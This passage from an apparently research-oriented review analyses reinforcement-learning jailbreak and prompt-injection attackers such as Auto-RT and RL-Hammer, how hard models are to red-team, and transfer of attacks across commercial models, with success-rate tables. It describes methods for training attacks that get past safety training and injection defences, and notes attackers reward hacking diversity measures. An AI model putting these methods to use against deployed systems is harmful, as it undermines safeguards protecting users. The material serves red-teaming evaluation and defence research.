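They send the same prompt to the target and then to each copy in order, recording 0 for a safe reply and 1 for a harmful one. If each copy is simply less safe than the last, the results change from 0 to 1 and stay there, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A sequence such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 contains an inversion, because the second copy gives a harmful reply to a prompt that weaker copies answer safely. The first model to do this is the first inverse for that prompt. A model's First Inverse Rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse.

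The team picks the last copy before this rate rises sharply. They attribute the rise to damage that goes beyond safety and leaves the model's replies confused. Inversions reveal this damage because they are cases where a prompt breaks a safer model but not a weaker one, which contradicts the assumption behind the reward. A copy's own failure rate would not reveal it, because a confused model may also fail often.

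In tests on six targets with six copies each, the attacker did best with the copy chosen by this rule. Even weaker copies gave harmful answers more often but did not improve the attack on the real target. Applying the rule takes some judgement about when a rise counts as sharp.

### Ending an attempt before the target sees it

Auto-RT's other component, early termination, deals with the secondary rewards that can dominate training when every attack fails. Before the target receives a prompt, the system checks that the strategy is not too similar to earlier ones and that the reworded request keeps the original's meaning. The attempt ends with a penalty if either check fails; otherwise, its reward depends only on the safety score.

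Novelty beyond the threshold adds no reward, so an attacker that never succeeds can't keep raising its reward by becoming more unusual. Early termination also saves the calls to the target that would have been spent on repetitive or irrelevant prompts. But when every strategy passes the checks and every attack fails, all the rewards are equal again, and the attacker can't learn from them which strategies to pursue. The abstract of the later ICLR 2026 version of *Auto-RT* describes a similar component, Dynamic Strategy Pruning, which cuts off highly redundant lines of search early.

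### Sixteen targets that refuse at different rates

The January 2025 experiments covered 16 open models. The team trained on half of a set of HarmBench requests and tested on the other half. They compared Auto-RT with plain reinforcement learning, unaltered requests, and few-shot sampling, in which an untrained attacker gets four example strategies before writing its own. The table lists the targets from lowest to highest direct success rate.

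| Target | Direct request | Few-shot sampling | Plain RL | Auto-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.45% | 6.84% | 0.50% | 13.50% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.30% | 5.88% | 2.05% | 11.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.55% | 3.74% | 44.85% | 44.80% |
| R2D2 | 1.70% | 27.18% | 8.60% | 12.45% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05% | 5.64% | 6.15% | 48.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.20% | 9.42% | 14.55% | 15.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.80% | 15.42% | 15.65% | 17.15% |
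| Qwen 1.5 4B | 12.50% | 27.24% | 17.45% | 51.30% |
| Yi 6B | 13.45% | 36.00% | 33.80% | 52.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.30% | 30.94% | 20.35% | 42.20% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.60% | 20.80% | 17.80% | 55.35% |
| Yi 9B | 16.75% | 28.06% | 39.75% | 49.20% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 17.20% | 18.78% | 17.75% | 42.50% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 21.70% | 23.80% | 32.60% | 49.85% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.80% | 29.58% | 31.95% | 56.40% |
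| Mistral 7B | 48.50% | 51.54% | 44.20% | 52.65% |

Except for direct requests, each figure is the average over a method's 100 best strategies, which the team ranked by their success on the same test requests. The figures therefore show each method's best results, which are partly due to luck, and a typical strategy would do worse. Selecting the best strategies also exaggerates the gap between direct requests and the other methods.

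Models that refuse direct requests about equally often can differ widely in how hard they are to attack with reinforcement learning. Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B answered 1.30% and 1.55% of direct requests, but plain RL reached 2.05% on Llama and 44.85% on Gemma. Across all 16 targets the two measures tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the exceptions that matter to an evaluator are among the models that look safest on direct requests.

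The two Gemma models refuse direct requests at similar rates, but plain RL had a much lower success rate against the smaller one, Gemma 2 2B (6.15%), than against the larger (44.85%). With Auto-RT, the smaller model is slightly easier to attack than the larger. An evaluator who had only the plain RL results would have overestimated Gemma 2 2B's robustness. The table gives a single figure for each method and target, so part of the difference may be luck, since one run may have had an early success and the other not.

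Auto-RT's own results fall into two bands, 42% to 57% on eleven targets and 11% to 18% on the other five. The lower band consists of the two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and R2D2. All five answered fewer than 4% of direct requests, but so did both Gemma models, which are in the higher band. A high refusal rate thus seems necessary but not sufficient for a target to resist this attacker.

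### When sampling beats training

R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B that HarmBench's creators trained to withstand attacks. Few-shot sampling succeeded against it 27.18% of the time, more than three times the rate of plain RL and more than twice that of Auto-RT. The Auto-RT paper treats these results as evidence that R2D2's defences are effective. That is hard to accept when few-shot sampling, which uses an untrained attacker, got past them so much more often. The low rates for both RL methods reflect where those attackers searched more than how strong the defences are.

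The team then defended each target against the strategies from the first round and attacked again. On R2D2, Auto-RT's success rate rose from 12.45% to 41.78%, so the first result was not the method's upper limit. The new defence may have damaged the old one, or the second attack may have found a weakness that the first had missed.

Few-shot sampling also beat plain RL on eight other targets. On Llama 2 7B it reached 6.84%, compared with 0.50% for plain RL, so workable strategies existed and a model of the attacker's size could write them. The comparison is slightly unfair because the sampling procedure selects its examples from earlier strategies. Still, the result resembles that of PPO with novelty on Gemma-2b-it, where the attacker ended training worse than it started.

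AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve handwritten jailbreaks, averaged 55.23% over the 16 models, compared with 38.38% for Auto-RT. After the targets were defended against the first round of attacks, AutoDAN fell to 17.88%, while Auto-RT barely changed, at 38.19%. Auto-RT has the advantage of continuing to find new strategies, but handwritten attacks are also worth trying when an evaluator wants to know how easily a model breaks today.

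### What each component contributes

The team also trained attackers with only one of the two components.

| Target | Plain RL | Early termination only | Weakened copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.50% | 0.62% | 8.20% | 13.50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.80% | 22.92% | 35.20% | 55.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.55% | 15.00% | 14.60% | 15.00% |
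| Gemma 2 9B | 44.85% | 44.80% | 44.70% | 44.80% |
| Average of all 16 | 21.75% | 24.67% | 29.18% | 38.38% |

The results on Llama 2 7B are the clearest evidence that scarce feedback was part of the problem. Early termination, which adds no information about near misses, barely helped, while using the weakened copy raised the rate from 0.50% to 8.20%.

On average, the two components together gain 16.6 percentage points, more than the sum of their separate gains (about 10). Differences in how varied the strategies were may explain this. With the copy alone, the strategies' average similarity to one another rose from 0.57 to 0.61, so the attacker was repeating itself more. With both components, it fell to 0.52. Partial credit makes it easier for the attacker to settle on strategies that break only the copy, and the check for repetition probably forces it to keep looking.

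That average gain is the paper's headline figure of 16.63%. The ICLR abstract gives it as an improvement of "up to 16.63%", which does not fit the January results, where the gain on Gemma 2 2B is 42 points.

Neither component made much difference on Llama 3 8B, where all four versions ended between 14.55% and 15.00%. Something other than sparse reward must have been limiting the attacker, possibly the part that rewords requests, which the team left untrained and named as a limitation.

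Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, reached 58.5% on a Llama 3 model of the same size with an attacker that writes a separate prompt for each request. Their judge and counting method differed, so the gap does not show which method is better. But it suggests that Auto-RT's 15% reflects a limit of its attacker more than a property of the target.

Guo and colleagues also used weakened copies, but they did not add scores from two models. They trained their attacker against three copies in turn, starting with the weakest, so an easy success on a copy could never offset a failure on the target within the same reward. The reward rose steadily during this training, but it did not for an attacker trained directly on the unweakened model. Some of this difference is expected, because weakened models give harmful answers more readily. The rising reward shows that the attacker had a usable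 training signal, but only a test on unweakened models can show whether what it learned also works on them.

### Denser feedback on easier targets

More frequent feedback is not always better. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, trained a small network to choose how a helper model should rewrite each prompt. They compared two rewards, both based on how similar the target's reply was to a reference answer. The dense reward was the average similarity, and the sparse reward was 1 only if the similarity passed a threshold.

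| Target | Direct request | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.75% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward fails on targets that refuse often, while on easier targets the dense reward steers the attacker towards replies that resemble the reference but aren't successes. The evidence that the dense reward hurts on easier targets is stronger than the evidence that it helps on harder ones, because the confidence intervals for the two rewards are well apart on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya but overlap on both Llama models. When the researchers added separate safety filters to the targets, which makes successes scarcer, the dense reward did better than the sparse one in every combination.

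The rate of direct refusals does not explain the pattern well. Qwen3-4B answered fewer direct requests than Llama-3.2-3B (both estimates are rough), yet it was a much easier target for reinforcement learning. A tester therefore cannot tell from the refusal rate alone whether an attacker needs a denser reward against a given target.

Auto-RT's weakened copy seems to carry less of this risk. Used alone, it lowered the success rate on only one of the 16 targets, Gemma 2 9B, by 0.15 points. A weakened copy presumably shares many of the target's weaknesses, which makes it a better guide than similarity to a reference answer.

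### Targets that outsiders cannot weaken

A developer can make a less safe copy of its own model, but an outside evaluator testing a commercial model usually has no access to the weights. Auto-RT simulated this situation by treating two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, as closed and obtaining a less safe version of each without changing its weights. Auto-RT reached 14.88% on Llama and 14.47% on Qwen, compared with 4.99% and 4.53% for plain RL.

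The tripling suggests that a rough substitute for the copy can still provide useful feedback. But both test models are open, and neither had the input filters and account monitoring that many commercial services use. A provider's safeguards might well block the less safe version, leaving the attacker with only the target's refusals. An outsider could instead train on a different, easier model, as RL-Hammer does, but would have less reason to expect that whatever breaks the target will also break that model.

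## Six hundred attacker and target pairs: what makes a target hard

A model can be hard to attack because its developer trained it heavily to refuse, or because it is capable enough to recognise a disguised harmful request. Either way, an attacker has few successes to learn from, and we can't tell from the refusal rate which is the cause. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared more than 600 attacker and target pairs to find out how much the difficulty depends on capability.

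Each attacker was a language model that followed written instructions for an existing attack method and did not learn from reward. The results therefore measure how rare success is before training, not how often an attacker could succeed after it. The two rates can differ enormously, as they did for Kwon and colleagues' attacker.

### The pairs and the attacks

Twenty-two open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families served as both attackers and targets. Seven closed commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic served only as targets, bringing the number of targets to 29. Safety-tuned models often refuse to help with red teaming, which would have made them look like unskilled attackers, so the researchers first removed refusals from the attackers but not from the targets.

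The attackers used four methods. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker revises its prompts based on the target's earlier replies. Crescendo spreads an attack over a conversation, and PAP makes separate attempts at persuasion without feedback. Attackers had up to 25 attempts per method at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

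With 25 attempts, an independent chance of only 2.7% per attempt would be enough to break half the requests.

### Fitting success to the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law, on which random guessing scores about 0.11. They converted the scores with the logit function:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts about six times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, because it removes most of the remaining errors. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the researchers fitted a straight line for each target:

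logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

When converted back to ordinary percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The slope k sets how quickly success rises as the attacker gets stronger. The constant b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. That rate is 50% when b = 0, and a negative b means a harder target.

An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores on the psychology, health and philosophy parts of the exam correlated more strongly with success than scores in science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that persuasion may be part of the skill, though a correlation with exam scores is weak evidence for that.

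Targets, by contrast, were harder to attack when their scores were higher. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and then fell rapidly. A sigmoid fitted to these maximum rates accounts for 83% of their variation (R² = 0.83). That figure excludes four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, which were far more robust than their scores would predict.

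### How well the target's capability explains its difficulty

The evidence about attackers is better controlled than the evidence about targets. When many attackers face the same target, its safety tuning stays fixed, so differences in success must come from the attackers. But when one target is harder to attack than another, the cause could be anything their developers did.

The separate curves don't help with this because the target's own score is constant within each curve. Replacing that score with any other number would change b to compensate but leave k and the quality of the fit the same, so each curve tests only whether stronger attackers do better. If the gap explained everything, all the targets would share the same k and b, but they don't. The values of b range from −4.15 for Llama 2 7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5 32B, which means that an attacker as capable as its target breaks about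 2% of requests on the first and 95% on the second.

The steep part of the curve for targets also depends on closed commercial models, since no open target scored much above 0.63. The developers of the closed models may also have spent more on safety, and these models faced fewer attacks. To save money, the researchers did not run Crescendo or PAP against them and ran TAP only with the most capable attackers. Crescendo and PAP were the methods that did comparatively well on robust targets, so leaving them out may have made the closed models look harder to attack than they were.

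One result does support capability as the explanation. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 targets came close to predicting attackers' success against the closed reasoning models. If those models had owed most of their robustness to exceptional safety tuning, they should have been harder to break than the curve predicted.

### Four early Llama models

The four exceptions are Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates calculated from the fitted lines for these four targets and five others. The strongest attacker is Qwen2.5 72B.

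| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Success of an equally capable attacker | Success of the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 2% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.22 | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.26 | 2% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.27 | 44% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 62% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.33 | 5% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 39% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 94% | 99% |

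The figures are rough, because the fits seem to cover only two of the four attack methods and the lines for Llama 2 7B and 13B fit their data poorly. But the differences are far too large for that to matter much.

The comparison with Vicuna is the most informative. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B started from the same pretrained model, yet the strongest attacker breaks 93% of requests on Vicuna and 12% on Llama 2. Capability can't account for this gap, because the two models have almost the same exam score. They differ only in their later training, and Meta's training of Llama 2 included a great deal of safety tuning.

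An attacker starting reinforcement learning would therefore get frequent feedback against Vicuna and little against Llama 2. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Vicuna's 93% success rate within 25 attempts would correspond to about 10% per attempt, and Llama 2's 12% to about 0.5%. With groups of eight attempts, 57% of groups would be informative against Vicuna and 4% against Llama 2. These figures are rough because real attempts are neither independent nor equally promising. They also assume a 72-billion-parameter attacker, which is far larger than most attackers researchers train.

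Panfilov and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions. Llama 2 occasionally refuses harmless requests, so some of its robustness comes from refusing too much, which makes it less useful. Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks during its safety tuning (adversarial training), which may protect it against these methods more than against attacks in general. Auto-RT's trained attackers also did badly against three of the four, but they did about as badly against Qwen2.5 14B, which the prompted attackers broke easily.

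Later Llama models return to the pattern of the other families. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly the same exam score as Llama 3 8B, but the strongest attacker succeeds twice as often against it. The size of this difference may depend on the attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used a different set of prompts and found nearly equal success rates, 17.2% on Llama 3 8B and 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B was again much easier to attack than either, at 62.0%.

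### Capability as a stand-in for safety effort

Ideally, the fit would include a measure of how much safety training each target had received. Panfilov and colleagues suggest the amount of computation spent on safety tuning, but developers rarely publish it. The researchers instead used the target's exam score as a proxy for both its defences and its general ability, and they acknowledge that the early Llama models show the weakness of this choice. Newer, more capable models have often had more safety training too, so some of the effect attributed to exam scores may come from that training.

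The researchers also gave every target Llama 2's safety prompt as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They wanted all the targets to start with a common idea of what to refuse, and with the prompt in place, most of them rarely complied with direct requests. But capable models tend to follow instructions better, so models with high exam scores could have been harder targets partly because they obeyed the prompt more reliably. They would lose that advantage in a product without such a prompt. The prompt may also have suited the Llama 2 models best, since Meta wrote it for them. Repeating some of the pairs without the prompt would settle both points.

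The percentages in the table depend on the choice of requests as well as on the targets. When the researchers ran PAIR on 50 requests from another collection, ClearHarm, every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench, but stronger attackers still did better.

The paper also acknowledges that its four attack methods don't cover everything a human tester might try, and that people who find a trick that works on one request try it on the next. Reinforcement learning could turn a weak model into a far better attacker without changing its exam score, so the capability gap would not reflect the improvement. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. This limits the problem for their forecasts, but not for an evaluator who trains an attacker directly on the model under test.

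### Does red teaming get harder as models improve?

Panfilov and colleagues use the median of the fitted curves to forecast that human red-teamers will become steadily less effective. They model a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which future models will exceed. This relies on the large assumption that an exam can measure skill at persuading a model in people as it does in language models. Later measurements of human effort allow at least a partial check.

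The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests commercial models by looking for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The second took longer partly because it required a new attack, whereas an already public one worked on the first. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

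The direction fits the forecast, but AISI attributes the increase mainly to the work companies put into their defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same testing, Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The model's general capability is the same for both, so it can't explain the 30-fold difference. The difference comes from how much the developer has invested in defending each subject, including separate classifiers that check the conversation. Davies calls time to jailbreak a rough metric, and it surely depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

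AISI also compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and found an R² of only 0.097. The data came from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated jobs. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly more robust.

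Capability explains 83% of the variation in Panfilov and colleagues' study but less than 10% in the competition. The 83% excludes the four models that fit worst, but the range of targets probably explains more of the gap. Panfilov and colleagues included models that scored barely above guessing, while the competition used only leading models of its time, and correlations shrink when the range is narrow. The attackers also differed. Panfilov's were weaker than the closed models they faced, while the people in the competition may not have had that disadvantage. Capability may therefore matter a lot when a weak attacker faces a strong model, and much less when skilled people attack leading models. An evaluator choosing between current commercial models is mostly in the second situation.

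Results for prompt injection are similar, although it tests a different skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, and capability was only weakly related to robustness overall.

### Uneven progress in 2026

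By July 2026, the differences between developers were larger than most differences between model generations. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the non-profit FAR.AI with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding one this way ranged from $58 for Grok to more than $14,000 for Claude and GPT.

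These figures come from automated search, so they can't be converted into AISI's hours of expert work. The search also excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, and a trained attacker does adapt to them. So, like Panfilov's results, the figures describe the difficulty an attacker faces at the start. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

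Newer versions were not always harder to break. Experts choosing the combinations by hand found 10 universal jailbreaks on biological subjects for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects, and random search found more universal jailbreaks against it overall. The test can't show a trend for Anthropic or OpenAI because it had also found none against their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

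In a test that did produce successes against Anthropic's models, the newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest of three to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP and PAP, two of the methods in Panfilov's comparison. Together they succeeded on 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from simple persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. About 3% of groups of eight attempts would be informative at the lower rate and about 47% at the higher rate, so an attacker could learn much more easily from the newer model.

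Developers have begun to publish a little about the effort behind their safeguards. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is about 80 years on a single chip. This figure is closer than an exam score to the measure of safety effort that Panfilov and colleagues wanted, but it covers only the search for weaknesses, not the training that followed. Without comparable figures from other developers, nobody can yet plot robustness against safety effort as Panfilov and colleagues plotted it against capability.

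## Training on an easy and a hard target at once: RL-Hammer

A tester who can't make a weaker copy of the target can still find another model that is easier to attack. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, train one attacker against the target and an easier model at the same time. They call the method RL-Hammer and use it mainly for prompt injection. They say plain GRPO fails against well-defended models mainly because rewards are sparse.

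### Planted instructions in InjecAgent

Most of the experiments use *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions, giving 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to book it. Thirty of the planted instructions harm the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking a door, and the other 32 steal data. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction 24% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never followed the same fixed instructions.

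RL-Hammer uses only the 510 direct-harm cases, with 310 for training and 100 for the final test. These cases share 30 attacker goals, so if the split was random, almost every goal in the test also appeared in training. The attacker sees the goal but not the user's request, so the test would then measure how well the attacker's prompts work in new settings, and would be weak evidence of how well they work for new goals.

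Success rates on InjecAgent also depend on how the tester formats the conversation. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, examined Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in tool outputs. Its developers had measured an attack success rate of 0.5%, but Shilov and colleagues measured 5% with the model's built-in tool calling. When they recreated the developers' format, which writes tool calls as ordinary text, at least 90% of the model's outputs were invalid, and the scoring counted those as failed attacks. Wen and colleagues used text prompts for the Llama models and built-in tool calling for the commercial ones, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

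### Two failures

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, its prompts worked on another copy of the same model 25% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of groups of eight would be informative. Plain GRPO raised the success rate to about 60%. Against commercial models and Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller model with the same defence, the untrained attacker succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time, and its success rate stayed near zero even after long training with plain GRPO.

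Wen and colleagues then tried training the attacker on the easy model first and continuing on the hard one. This also failed against GPT-4o, where rewards stayed near zero as training continued. They conclude that the attacker had overfitted, learning what works specifically on the easy model.

They also noticed that, midway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote prompts that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. These prompts earned no more reward than ones that beat only the easy model, so the attacker had no incentive to keep producing them. RL-Hammer attackers also tend to settle on a single pattern. By the time training moves to the hard model, eight attempts may be so alike that they are little more useful than one.

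The severity of the overfitting varied by target. An attacker trained only on the easy model succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-4o, 13% against Claude-4-Sonnet, and 43% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which shares its base model with the easy target. The latter two rates would give plenty of informative groups, so training on the easy model first and then on the target might well have worked for Claude-4-Sonnet and Meta-SecAlign-8B.

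### Partial reward for beating either model

RL-Hammer sends each prompt to both models and pays the attacker according to which of them it beats.

| The attack works on | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both models | 1 |
| The hard model only | α |
| The easy model only | 1 − α |
| Neither | 0 |

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The four cases are equivalent to a weighted average:

reward = α × (success on hard) + (1 − α) × (success on easy)

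A prompt scores 1 against a model if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. When α is one half, the reward is the fraction of the two models that the prompt succeeds against.

Unlike Auto-RT, this scheme also rewards a prompt that works only on the hard model, which matters because two unrelated models may not share weaknesses. The attacker trained with Claude-3.5-Sonnet as its hard target ended with a higher success rate on Claude (83%) than on the Llama model chosen as the easy target (74%).

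Suppose all eight prompts in a group fail against the hard model and two succeed against the easy model. Training on the hard model alone would give eight zeros and no update. Under the joint reward, two prompts get 1 − α and six get 0, so the mean is (1 − α)/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.433 × (1 − α). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels 1 − α, so the two successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58, whatever the value of α.

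The group now produces an update, but it is the same one that training on the easy model alone would have produced. Joint training makes a difference once a prompt beats both models. If α is one half and, in a group of eight prompts, one beats both models, three beat only the easy one and four beat neither, the advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90, respectively. The attacker shifts almost four times as strongly towards the prompt that beat both as towards each of those that beat only the easy model.

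This extra guidance helps only if the attacker starts to succeed on the hard model before all its prompts beat the easy one. Once they all do, all eight prompts in a group earn at least 1 − α, and only the hard model's responses can make their rewards differ. A group with no success on the hard model then provides no training signal, just as in direct training. An attacker that masters the easy model with a pattern the hard model resists is therefore in the same position as if it had trained on the two models in sequence.

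Wen and colleagues tested the components separately. When they trained on the robust model alone, the reward stayed close to zero throughout. With both models, the reward rose first on the easy one and then gradually on the robust one, until it was high on both. Replacing the partial reward with an all-or-nothing one made learning much slower and the final attacks much weaker. The all-or-nothing version probably rewarded only prompts that beat both models. If so, the attacker's slow progress suggests that such prompts were rare but not absent.

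### No KL penalty, and no bonus for format

RL-Hammer drops the KL penalty that keeps the attacker close to its starting model. Wen and colleagues wanted a specialist in prompt injection and did not mind if it lost other abilities. In their tests, larger penalties consistently gave lower rewards, and even a small one made the attacker noticeably worse. Removing the penalty also saves memory and time, because training no longer needs to run the starting model for comparison.

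This contradicts Zheng and colleagues, who found the KL term essential in their benchmark, though the two groups had partly different goals. RL-Hammer's prompts stayed readable without the penalty, probably because the attacker began as a fluent language model, but they were also very repetitive. Wen and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of prompts, and it classified 96% of the pairs as relying on the same strategy. Separate training runs settled on different strategies, so training several attackers gives some variety that a single attacker lacks.

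Adding rewards for diversity improved the measured diversity while keeping success at 97% or above. But when Wen and colleagues read the prompts, they found that the attackers were reward hacking the diversity measures by repeating the same underlying attack with changed capitalisation or an irrelevant question in front.

The attacker also has to put its finished prompt between a pair of markers. Without this rule, it sometimes produced extremely long, repetitive text. It gets a reward only if the attack succeeds and the format is correct. When Wen and colleagues tried rewarding format separately, the attacker quickly learned the format and neglected the attack, even when the format reward had a small weight.

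The format bonus's small weight probably didn't help because GRPO cancels the weight when every attack in a group fails, as it does with a fluency bonus. The bonus should stop mattering once every prompt has the right format, so any lasting damage must happen before then, perhaps because the attacker has narrowed its range to a few safe, well-formatted prompts.

### From 0% to 98% on GPT-4o

Joint training raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to 98%. The table gives results for selected attackers and targets on InjecAgent. Every attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well as the models in the first column.

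| Hard target in training | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 11% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63% | 29% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

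Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their results for GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet are slightly below 80%. By comparison, the fixed instructions did not succeed against any of the GPT-5 or Claude-4 models.

Transfer was uneven both between and within model families. The attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version 99% of the time, but the one trained against GPT-5-mini failed completely against GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 to that attacker's training raised its success rate there to 72% but lowered its rate on GPT-5-mini from 92% to 29%. No attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded against it more than 1% of the time, so a tester who used only those attackers would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune.

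That comparison also shows that a finished attacker's transfer rate is a poor test of whether joint training can work. The attacker trained with GPT-5-mini had a 0% success rate on GPT-5, but training on both models must have produced prompts that succeeded against GPT-5 at some point.

InjecAgent is unusually easy for an attacker because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. Wen and colleagues also tested RL-Hammer on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent can choose among all the tools in a simulated workplace or service. There it reached attack success rates of 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. But even when the agents received the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, they completed only 63% and 40% of them, respectively. Much of their apparent resistance was therefore because they couldn't carry out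 the task.

The recipe also worked for jailbreaks. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, it succeeded 99% of the time against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, the attacker from Guo and colleagues, succeeded 10% and 1% of the time, respectively, with a single attempt.

### When attacks on the easy model do not carry over

Shilov and colleagues repeated RL-Hammer's training in October 2026 against stronger defences. Their defence, Heads of Security, adjusts how strongly each part of a model attends to untrusted text. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and compared it with the SecAlign training method. The success rates below are from the attackers' training, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6-Luna ran at the reasoning efforts shown.

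| Hard target | Success on hard target | Success on easy target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign, medium effort | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security, low effort | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security, medium effort | 3.2% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign, first run | 53.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign, second run | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security | 0.0% | 100.0% |
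| GPT-5.6-Luna, low effort | 40.2% | 97.7% |

Every attacker learned to beat its easy target, so they all received reward. But what the attacker learned on the easy target did not help at all against Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security. The same SecAlign-defended model also looks far safer in the first of its two runs than in the second, which shows how much chance can affect the results.

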